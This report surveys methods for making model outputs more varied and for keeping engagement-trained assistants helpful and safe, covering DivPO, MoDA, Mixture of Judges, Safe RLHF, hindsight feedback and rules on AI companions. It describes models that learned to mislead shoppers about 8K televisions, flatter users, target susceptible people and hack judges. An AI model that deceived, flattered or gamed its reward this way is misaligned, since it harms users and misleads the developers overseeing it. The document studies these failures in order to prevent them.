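When each output belongs to exactly one type and type d has probability q_d, the expected score is Σ_d [1 − (1 − q_d)^k], the average number of types that appear among k outputs. Suppose a family asks for two stories, and the assistant writes each one about the rabbit with probability 0.88 or the lighthouse with probability 0.12. The two stories then cover 1.21 plots on average, while an even split would cover the maximum of 1.5. If k is 1, every split scores 1, so a reward for single outputs can't teach a model to cover several types.

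The team first trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator, with seven colour rewards computed from the pixels. They generated 12 images per prompt, took the best score for each colour, and averaged those scores. The original model scored 0.236, a version trained on each image separately scored 0.227, and the version trained on sets of images scored 0.370.

They then trained it to vary the apparent race of people in its pictures and tested it on 200 prompts naming occupations. Their fairness score is 1 when five broad racial categories are equally common across all the pictures combined. The score rose from 0.494 to 0.771, as measured by a classifier not used in training, and automatic measures of image quality stayed level or improved slightly. Most of the gains were smaller on a second generator, FLUX.1-dev.

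Someone who asks for a single occupation sees much less of this balance. In batches of 16 pictures per prompt, all five categories appeared for 19% of prompts, up from 9%. If the generator chose categories evenly at random, all five would appear for 86%. Most of the new balance therefore comes from different occupations leaning towards different groups.

Onoda and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a fixed list of types and can only promote types that the generator already produces. It would suit a bedtime-story assistant only if someone first listed the possible plots.

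### Changing the input

A model can also learn to give varied answers only when the prompt asks for them. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method called MoDA, which puts a line such as "You are role 3" before the user's request. The roles have numbers and no descriptions. During training, the model answers each request in six roles, and every answer receives

reward = λ_q × quality + λ_d × gate × distance + penalties

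Distance is how far the answer's embedding lies from the nearest of the other five. The gate is 1 if the answer reaches a minimum quality for that prompt and 0 otherwise, so a poor answer gets no reward for being different. The penalties apply to excessive length, switching language, and formatting errors such as mentioning the role. Without a role in the prompt, the model answers normally.

When asked for one book that often appears on lists of top books, Qwen3-8B named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six before training. After training, the six roles each named a different book: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *The Night Tiger*, *The Midnight Library* and *The Great Gatsby*. But four of these titles contain "night", and some of the books are doubtful answers.

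On open-ended requests the team kept out of training, the average embedding distance between Qwen3-8B's answers rose from 0.132 to 0.482. In the team's own training runs, DivPO reached 0.274 and two versions of DARLING reached 0.185 and 0.203. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on seven general tests also rose, from 62.9% to 73.2%, mostly because of large gains on two multiple-choice tests where the original model had done badly.

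DivPO beats DARLING in this comparison, whereas DARLING beat DivPO in Li and colleagues' tests. Each new method does best on a measure close to its own reward. DARLING trains against a classifier and leads on a count from a similar classifier, while MoDA trains on embedding distance and leads on that measure. *Forty Shades of Blue* also reports a third measure, based on a separate model that predicts whether two answers are conceptually different. On this measure, MoDA and the better version of DARLING score nearly the same, averaging 0.482 and 0.477 over four test sets. However, that version of DARLING lost more quality on some of the sets.

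The roles contribute little to the variety. In comparison runs, most of which had half as much training, MoDA with six roles reached a distance of 0.257, and a version that used "You are Role 1" for every answer reached 0.239. Adding roles to the untrained model's prompts gave only 0.145. Most of the gain must therefore come from the reward, and roles are useful mainly because a developer can omit them from the prompt.

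### Keeping the plan and changing the wording

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, address the loss of variety that happens when a model learns to imitate example answers, before any reward. They separate what an answer is about from how the model expresses it. If z is a short plan for the answer, then

P(y | x) = Σ_z R(z | x) × Q(y | x, z)

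where R is the probability of each plan for prompt x, and Q is the probability of answer y given the plan. The example answers should improve Q, but ordinary imitation also replaces R with whatever plans the examples happened to use.

In *annotation-anchored training*, every pretraining document starts with a few labels for its topic, field, events and people. The example answers used in fine-tuning have labels too, but the developer excludes them from the loss, so this stage doesn't train the model to favour the examples' labels. Given a request, the finished model writes its own labels first, then an answer that fits them. If 40% of the pretraining documents and 90% of the example answers were rabbit stories, ordinary fine-tuning would pull the share of rabbit stories in the model's output towards 90%. Annotation-anchored training would keep that share closer to 40% while still teaching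 the model what a good answer reads like.

In the test, models wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". A language model labelled each story's setting, genre, main character and five other features, and the team measured how varied the labels were. For a model with 2.5 billion parameters, the method closed about 85% of the gap in label variety between the model trained by ordinary imitation and the same model before imitation training.

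This is a strong result for the stage that caused the largest losses in Karouzos and colleagues' measurements, but the experiments only cover imitation. Rewarding the whole output would train the labels as well as the answer, so if rabbit stories scored slightly higher, the model could learn to write "rabbit" in its plan every time. A developer could leave the labels out of reward training too, though nobody seems to have tested this with a reward from users.

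### Changing only the sampling

*Verbalized sampling* needs no training. Zhang and colleagues, who measured annotators' preference for typical text, proposed it as a remedy for the loss of diversity. The prompt asks the model for several answers with a probability for each, and the software can then pick one at random according to those probabilities. A model asked for one bedtime story gives the most typical one, but it can't satisfy a request for five stories with probabilities by repeating that one.

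Springer and colleagues tested a similar method on the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They asked for several stories in one conversation and told the model to vary them, but did not ask for probabilities. The stories varied more than with a plain request but less than those from the same models before instruction training, so the prompt recovered only some of the lost diversity.

Other changes at this stage have clearer drawbacks. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, sharply reduced quality in the test with invented people. Another technique has the model write a random string and use it to choose its answer. In the tests in *Forty Shades of Blue*, this increased the distance between Qwen3-8B's answers only from 0.136 to 0.178, and the model's quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.90 to 0.46.

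Drawing more answers from a model can add little diversity. d'Aliberti and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol 128 graph-colouring problems with several valid solutions each. All 1,024 of its answers were correct, but eight attempts at a problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. On several kinds of task, it found far fewer solutions than are known, even with 512 attempts per problem.

Mixing models does better in their tests because different models converge on different answers, so two together cover more solutions than either alone. The gain may be smaller for stories and metaphors, where Jiang and colleagues found that models from different companies produce similar outputs.

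In 2024 the company Chai described a test of mixing on its own app. For each reply, the system picked at random from several small chat models, each given the same conversation. Chai reported higher engagement and retention than with a single much larger model. Variety is one possible reason, but the small models also differed from the large one in training and style, and the test didn't separate these effects.

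### What variety costs

Rewarding variety can lead the policy to vary its outputs in useless ways, and *Forty Shades of Blue* shows how easily this happens. The table gives average accuracy on the seven general tests with and without a role in the prompt, and the distance between answers to open-ended requests.

| Reward | Accuracy, no role | Accuracy, with roles | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
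| Quality plus distance, weight 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Quality plus distance, weight 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Distance only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Distance counted only above the quality gate | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

At a weight of 10, the model answered almost no questions correctly when it had a role, but its accuracy without a role looked normal. A developer who tested it only without a role would have missed the failure.

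The gate prevented that collapse here, but it isn't strict. The minimum is the lowest score among five answers from the original model, plus a fraction of the gap between their highest score and their average. If the scores run from 2 to 5 with an average of 4, adding the whole gap raises the minimum only to 3, which is still below average. MoDA gives distance a weight of 100 and quality a weight of 1, so an answer that passes the gate gains far more from being different than from being good.

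This may explain MoDA's results when Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning before answering. MoDA raised the distance between the model's answers to 0.909, close to the level of the models that had stopped making sense, and quality on NoveltyBench fell from 4.90 to 3.39. On a test of scientific hypotheses, distance rose almost as much but quality fell only from 3.93 to 3.71, so the answers weren't simply nonsense. A third model, GLM-4-9B, learned to open its answers with pointless preambles, and removing them raised its quality score by 20%.

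The methods also differ in how much work they need and in what happens when a question has only one right answer.

| Method | Extra work | When one answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| DivPO | Little beyond ordinary DPO | A small ρ keeps the best-scored answers |
| DARLING | Comparing answers in pairs, 28 pairs for a group of eight | Wrong answers must score near zero |
| Inverse probability scaling | Grouping and counting outcomes | Wrong answers must score exactly zero |
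| Rewards for sets | More samples as the list of types grows | Unsuitable if the prompt implies one type |
| MoDA | About a day on four H200 chips for two passes through the data | Leave out the role |
| Annotation-anchored training | Labels throughout the first stage of training | The plan can vary while the answer stays the same |
| Verbalized sampling | Several answers for every request | Use an ordinary prompt |

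DARLING can reward a wrong answer more than a right one, even when the reward model gives the wrong answer a much lower quality score. If seven of eight answers are right and equivalent, each gets a reward of a seventh of its quality score, or about 0.14 if that score is 1. If the eighth answer is wrong but the reward model scores it at 0.2, it would get a larger reward. This can't happen when a program checks the answers and gives wrong ones zero, but a reward model trained on hearts seldom predicts zero.

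Annotation-anchored training is the hardest to adopt, because a company can't add labels to documents that its model has already learned from. DivPO is the easiest, and a company that already trains on user signals could use its own reward model to form the good and poor groups.

### No test with live users yet

Nobody appears to have shown that any of these training methods raises real users' engagement. Li and colleagues and Lanchantin and colleagues did most of their work at Meta, which has enough users for such a test, but they relied on automatic judges. Onoda and colleagues leave human evaluation to future work. The closest evidence from live use comes from Chai's mixed models, which were not trained for diversity.

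The usual A/B test might not detect a benefit, because families would notice repetition only after several evenings. For a fair test, researchers would have to keep each family on one version for weeks, compare how many still use each version, and ask families whether the stories have started to sound alike.

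## Keeping engagement rewards within limits

A company that trains its assistant on heart reactions or further messages from users also wants the answers to be helpful and safe, so it has to combine several scores. It can add up the scores, giving each a weight, or it can set minimum scores for helpfulness and safety and maximise the engagement reward only among answers that meet them.

### Adding scores or setting a floor

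Suppose the parent has written a bedtime story and asks whether it is ready to send to a publisher. The opening is good but the ending doesn't work. The assistant drafts three answers, and reward models score each one, with weights of 0.5 for the user reward, 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety.

| Answer | User reward | Helpfulness | Safety | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls it brilliant and says to send it tonight | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.77 |
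| Praises the opening and explains what is wrong with the ending | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| Lists eleven faults | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.57 |

The flattering answer has the highest weighted sum, but requiring scores of at least 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety rules it out. The tactful answer is then selected because users like it better than the list of faults.

The developer could also get the tactful answer by changing the weights. If the user reward and helpfulness each had a weight of 0.4, the tactful answer would win by 0.76 to 0.72. But in any weighted sum, a high enough user reward can make up for poor helpfulness. Bradley-Terry scores have no upper limit, so if training produced a form of flattery with a user reward of 1.1, flattery would win again, by 0.80 to 0.76. With the floor, an answer with a helpfulness of 0.4 cannot win, however high its user reward.

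*JudgePanel* (2026) standardises each reward within its group before taking the weighted sum. This stops a reward from dominating just because its scores are more spread out. In the example, the tactful answer would win narrowly, but a heavier weight on the user reward would reverse the result.

A floor treats an answer with a helpfulness of 0.61 the same as one with 0.95, so training moves towards the most pleasing answer that barely qualifies. If every answer to a prompt fails, the policy has nothing good to learn from. The policy can also exploit mistakes in the scores that enforce the floor. Williams and colleagues saw something similar when a judge removed most of the harmful conversations and the model learned from the borderline ones that remained.

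A floor works best when the check is hard to fool. In *ReCode* (2025), a code-writing model gets credit for good reasoning only if its program runs correctly. The paper warns that adding the reasoning reward to the reward for correct programs would let the model raise its reasoning score without writing better programs. No comparable test exists for whether a parent's story is ready for a publisher.

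### Mixture of Judges

*The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024) presents an early method of this kind, developed at Meta, that included engagement among its goals. Its set of checks is called a Mixture of Judges.

1. The policy writes several answers to a prompt.
2. Judges check each answer. Some are programs that run code or count paragraphs, and others are language models that look for false claims, unsafe content or needless refusals. An answer has to pass every judge that applies to the prompt.
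3. An answer that passes receives the reward σ(r(answer) − r(baseline)), where the baseline is an existing answer to the same prompt. An answer that fails receives zero.
4. The update makes answers with high rewards more probable.

The formula in step 3 estimates how often people would prefer the new answer to the baseline. It makes rewards comparable between prompts, which raw Bradley-Terry scores aren't. A second version of the method uses rejection sampling. It discards answers that fail a judge's check or are too far from the reference model, then trains the policy to imitate the best of the rest.

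The team trained a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters on five tasks, each with its own prompts and selection of judges. General chat, instruction following and reasoning shared one reward model for helpfulness, while engagement and safety each had their own. For the engagement task, the team trained a predictor on real interactions to estimate whether a user would respond favourably. They then used its scores to label answers to about 130,000 prompts and trained the engagement reward model on those labels. They trained the comparison model with PPO, using a single reward model trained on all the data.

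| | Before | PPO | Judges, steps above | Judges, rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted engagement | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Safety violations | 3% | 3% | 5% | 2% |
| Needless refusals | 16% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Programming problems solved without examples | 15% | 0.6% | 76% | 70% |

The clearest benefit was in programming, where PPO's performance collapsed. Without the judges, the team's own method also lost much of its programming ability. The first version with judges merely matched PPO on engagement. It refused fewer harmless requests but gave more unsafe answers.

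The engagement result is weak evidence about real users, because the score came from the same predictor that labelled the training data. The factuality judge covered only part of the general chat task, and the safety judge apparently covered only harmful requests, so a false but flattering answer to an engagement prompt could have received a full reward.

Han and colleagues later used the rejection-sampling version to train Meta's assistant on users' heart reactions. Hearts had a separate set of prompts, so replies to those prompts didn't have to reach a minimum helpfulness score. The team proposed that requirement only afterwards.

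Later work has mostly applied the method to tasks whose answers a program can check. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) uses it to train models to correct their own reasoning, and *Think Smarter not Harder* (2025) uses it for mathematics.

### Limits that hold only on average

Another approach limits how often bad outcomes occur across all answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes the basic version, Safe RLHF, which trains one model to predict helpfulness and another to predict harm. The policy maximises helpfulness, with the usual KL penalty, while keeping average harm below a limit.

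Training subtracts λ times the predicted harm from the reward. The multiplier λ rises while measured harm is above the limit and falls when it is below, so the developer doesn't have to guess a weight in advance. Among the successors, HC-RLHF (2025) is designed to meet the limit with high confidence, and RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of harm as well as its average. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when average harm exceeds the limit.

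An average limit offers little protection against the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. Suppose the limit allows harmful answers in 3% of conversations and 2% of users are susceptible. A policy could harm every susceptible user and still meet the limit. To prevent this, the developer would need a separate limit for each group or a check on every answer. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* predicts that checking every answer would make training brittle, so its method avoids doing so.

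Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, shows two further ways in which such limits can fail. (This is a different Han from the one who led Meta's study of hearts.) First, the scores can be too high or too low overall. Han used an open language model to estimate how often a small vision-language model refused harmless requests. The language model ranked answers fairly well but estimated the refusal rate at 18% when it was really 2%. Because the limit was 10%, the multiplier kept rising even though the vision-language model was well within it. This discouraged refusals in general, which weakened the separate limit on harmful help.

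The second failure comes from how GRPO normalizes rewards. For a harmful request, let p be the predicted probability that an answer gives harmful help. The reward is 1 − p before the penalty and 1 − (1 + λ)p after it. Raising λ increases the differences between the answers' rewards and the standard deviation of those rewards by the same factor. GRPO divides the differences by the standard deviation, so λ cancels out and the limit has no effect on the update.

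Han corrected the level of the scores with about 200 labelled examples per question and standardised each objective before weighting it. The table shows the average of three training runs.

| Training | Harmful answers to adversarial prompts | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Limits, uncorrected scores | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Limits, corrected scores | 4.8% | 4.0% |

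The test used 1,037 adversarial prompts but only 100 harmless ones, so the refusal figures are imprecise. Han's model had two billion parameters and no engagement reward. The first failure could easily occur with user signals, though, because upsampling rare hearts also distorts their predicted rate. A company that wanted to limit that rate would have to correct the distortion first.

### Feedback after the outcome

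All of these methods judge an answer soon after the assistant writes it, but the parent who submits the story tonight won't learn until much later whether a publisher wants it.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, tests what happens when the person giving feedback sees an outcome before giving it. In the main experiment, a chatbot advises a shopper who might want a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features and prices of three products, but the shopper has to ask about them.

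During training, a larger language model played the shopper, decided what to buy and chose the better of two conversations. In the ordinary version, it chose between the conversations right after deciding what to buy. In the hindsight version, it was first told whether the product met the shopper's requirement. The simulated outcome didn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so a false claim could raise the shopper's hopes but couldn't make the product meet the requirement.

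With immediate feedback, ratings rose during training while the shopper's real benefit fell. The chatbot learned to say that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. With hindsight feedback, both ratings and benefit rose.

The team then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, each on 100 people. Participants chose whether to buy, rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase met the requirement and rated the chatbot again. Benefit was 1 for the cheapest suitable product, less for a more expensive suitable product, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for an unsuitable product. The regret rate is how often buyers chose to return the product.

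| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that compared these versions in an A/B test based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have seen no reason to reject the one that misled its users.

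Shopping is a favourable case for this method because product features, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, can be checked. The researchers also assigned the requirements and used prewritten replies, so participants weren't dealing with needs of their own. If a user asks for advice about a quarrel, a simulator has to predict how the other person will react, and its prediction may be wrong in the same way as the user's.

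A company could instead ask real users the next day, or a month later, whether an answer had helped. Fewer people would reply, and some wouldn't know whether it had, like the Claude users in Sharma and colleagues' study who went on believing something false.

### Value and dependence look alike in retention

Retention needs no survey, and it can discourage tricks that annoy people, such as the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues tested.

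Retention counts every returning user equally, whatever their reason for returning. Suppose 30 of 100 users return to one version of an assistant after a month, all because it is useful. With another version, 25 of 100 return because it is useful and 10 because they feel anxious without it. The second version scores higher on retention, by 35 to 30.

A good assistant can also give users less reason to return. If it helps a lonely user make up with a friend, the user may need the assistant less, and a reward based on retention would penalize that help.

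Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* summarises research in which users of companion apps said they felt closer to the chatbot than to their closest human friend. After a policy change at Replika, users mourned the altered companion. These reports don't show how common such attachment is, but people who feel this way would look like satisfied customers in a company's retention figures. To distinguish them from users who return because they are satisfied, the company would have to ask users whether they wish they used the product less.

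### Personal rewards and settings

A personal reward depends on the user as well as on the prompt and the answer, so it doesn't have to average over tastes. If 60% of families prefer the rabbit story and 40% prefer the lighthouse story, telling everyone the rabbit story satisfies 60%. An assistant that guesses each family's favourite correctly 80% of the time satisfies 80%.

Hearts are too rare to train a reward model for each person. At a rate of 0.1%, someone who receives 20 replies a day leaves one heart every 50 days. Developers can instead put a description of the user into the prompt, which lets the model learn from similar people.

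Jin and colleagues did this in 2025 with summaries of each user's past messages. In their test, a control model whose training ignored users' complaints showed most of the same gain, so personalisation may account for only a small part of it.

A model trained on a personal reward also learns which users respond to praise. If one parent always hearts compliments, the best policy under that parent's reward is to keep complimenting them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that adding a short profile of the user raised wrongful agreement in all 14 models they tested, even without further training. Removing notes about vulnerability may not help much, since Williams and colleagues' models learned to target susceptible users when the only difference in the notes was a favourite colour.

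Settings that users choose avoid some of this guesswork. Someone who asks in advance for blunt criticism makes that choice before a particular answer hurts their feelings. But another user may ask the assistant to always agree.

A sensible compromise is to apply the same minimum standard to everyone and let personal preferences decide among the answers that meet it. In the publisher example, most parents would get the tactful answer, those who had asked for bluntness would get the list of faults, and no one would be advised to send the story tonight. None of these experiments tested this combination, so the evidence for it is still indirect.

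### What to check before and after release

Before a release, a company can score the old and new versions of its model with a reward model that wasn't used in training. If the training reward rises and the independent score doesn't, the new version has probably learned to exploit the training reward.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) uses a stricter check in mathematics. Small models are trained on scores from a judge, a language model that is given their solutions but not the correct answers. Every five to ten updates, the researchers measure the models' accuracy on 200 problems held out from training. If the judge accepts more solutions while accuracy stays level, the models are learning to get wrong solutions accepted.

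Chat responses usually can't be checked against a correct answer, so the choice of the second reward model matters. Two reward models trained on the same heart reactions would probably both score goodbyes highly, so their scores would agree. A more useful second model would be trained on other people's judgements, such as those of annotators following instructions or users who have seen the outcome.

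A company should also break the results down by group, because a small group can suffer while the average improves. It rarely knows who is susceptible, but it may know users' ages, how many hours they spend on the product and how often they use it late at night. If it checks 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level, it should expect about one false alarm even when nothing has changed. It should therefore hold back the release while it retests any worrying result on new data.

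Measuring well-being requires a survey. To have an 80% chance of detecting even a change as small as a tenth of a standard deviation, the company needs about 1,600 replies for each version. If the group of interest makes up 2% of users, a random survey would need about 80,000 replies per version to include 1,600 from that group. Inviting a larger share of that group would require far fewer replies overall. The company should also survey people who have stopped using the product, since its effect on them may be why they left.

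These checks have to continue after release. A Help Net Security article points out that harm can build up over weeks even when each reply looks acceptable, so checks on individual replies miss it. The article also cites an analysis of more than 391,000 messages from users who had come to harm, which found sycophancy in over 70% of the messages. Because the analysis covered only users who had been harmed, it can't show how often sycophancy leads to harm. A company could investigate this by randomly assigning users to different versions of a model and following them for several months.

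### Rules on dependence and engagement

China has gone furthest in regulating the aims of such products. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other departments issued interim measures on human-like AI services. People's Daily Online's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reported their publication on 10 April, and they took effect on 15 July.

China's rules for virtual companions apply to services that offer continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character and way of talking. According to the law firm Hunton's summary, *China's First Regulatory Framework for Virtual Companions Soon to Take Effect*, they don't cover customer service, work assistants or education if these involve no such interaction. Several provisions concern engagement.

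- **Aims:** Providers may not make it a goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence, as HKCNA's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) explains. They must also be able to warn of excessive dependence.
- **Content:** Guo (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, lists bans on pandering to users excessively, on encouraging dependence that damages their real relationships, and on manipulating their emotions to induce unreasonable decisions.
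- **Interruptions:** The service must remind users after two hours of continuous use and show a pop-up if they show signs of dependence, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026).
- **Leaving:** Designs that make it hard to end a chat are illegal, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada yeni tehlike*, a Turkish newspaper report that draws on Bloomberg.
- **Assessment:** Providers must submit a safety assessment when they launch a service, and when they reach a million registered or 100,000 monthly users. Hunton says it must cover usage and users' ages, among other things.

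The ban on certain aims could apply to the training reward itself, and the ban on pandering comes close to a ban on sycophancy. But none of these accounts gives a test to separate dependence from ordinary enjoyment, or specifies which user signals a company may train on. A company could reward its model whenever users send another message, then say that its aim was entertainment. The measures might also not cover general assistants, even though people ask these assistants for personal advice.

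Yeniçağ reports that fines range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 for serious harm to life or health. These are small sums for a large company, but regulators can also stop new registrations or close the service. Xinhua reports that three major Chinese AI platforms, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, announced that they were suspending their AI agent features shortly before the measures took effect.

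American state laws focus on disclosure and on users in crisis. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Companies must also remind users at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human, although in California this applies only to users the company knows are minors. An earlier draft of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use, but legislators removed that provision before passing the bill.

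Reminders don't change the training reward. Their effect on users may also be small, since readers in a study by Cheng and colleagues were influenced by flattering replies even when they knew an AI had written them.
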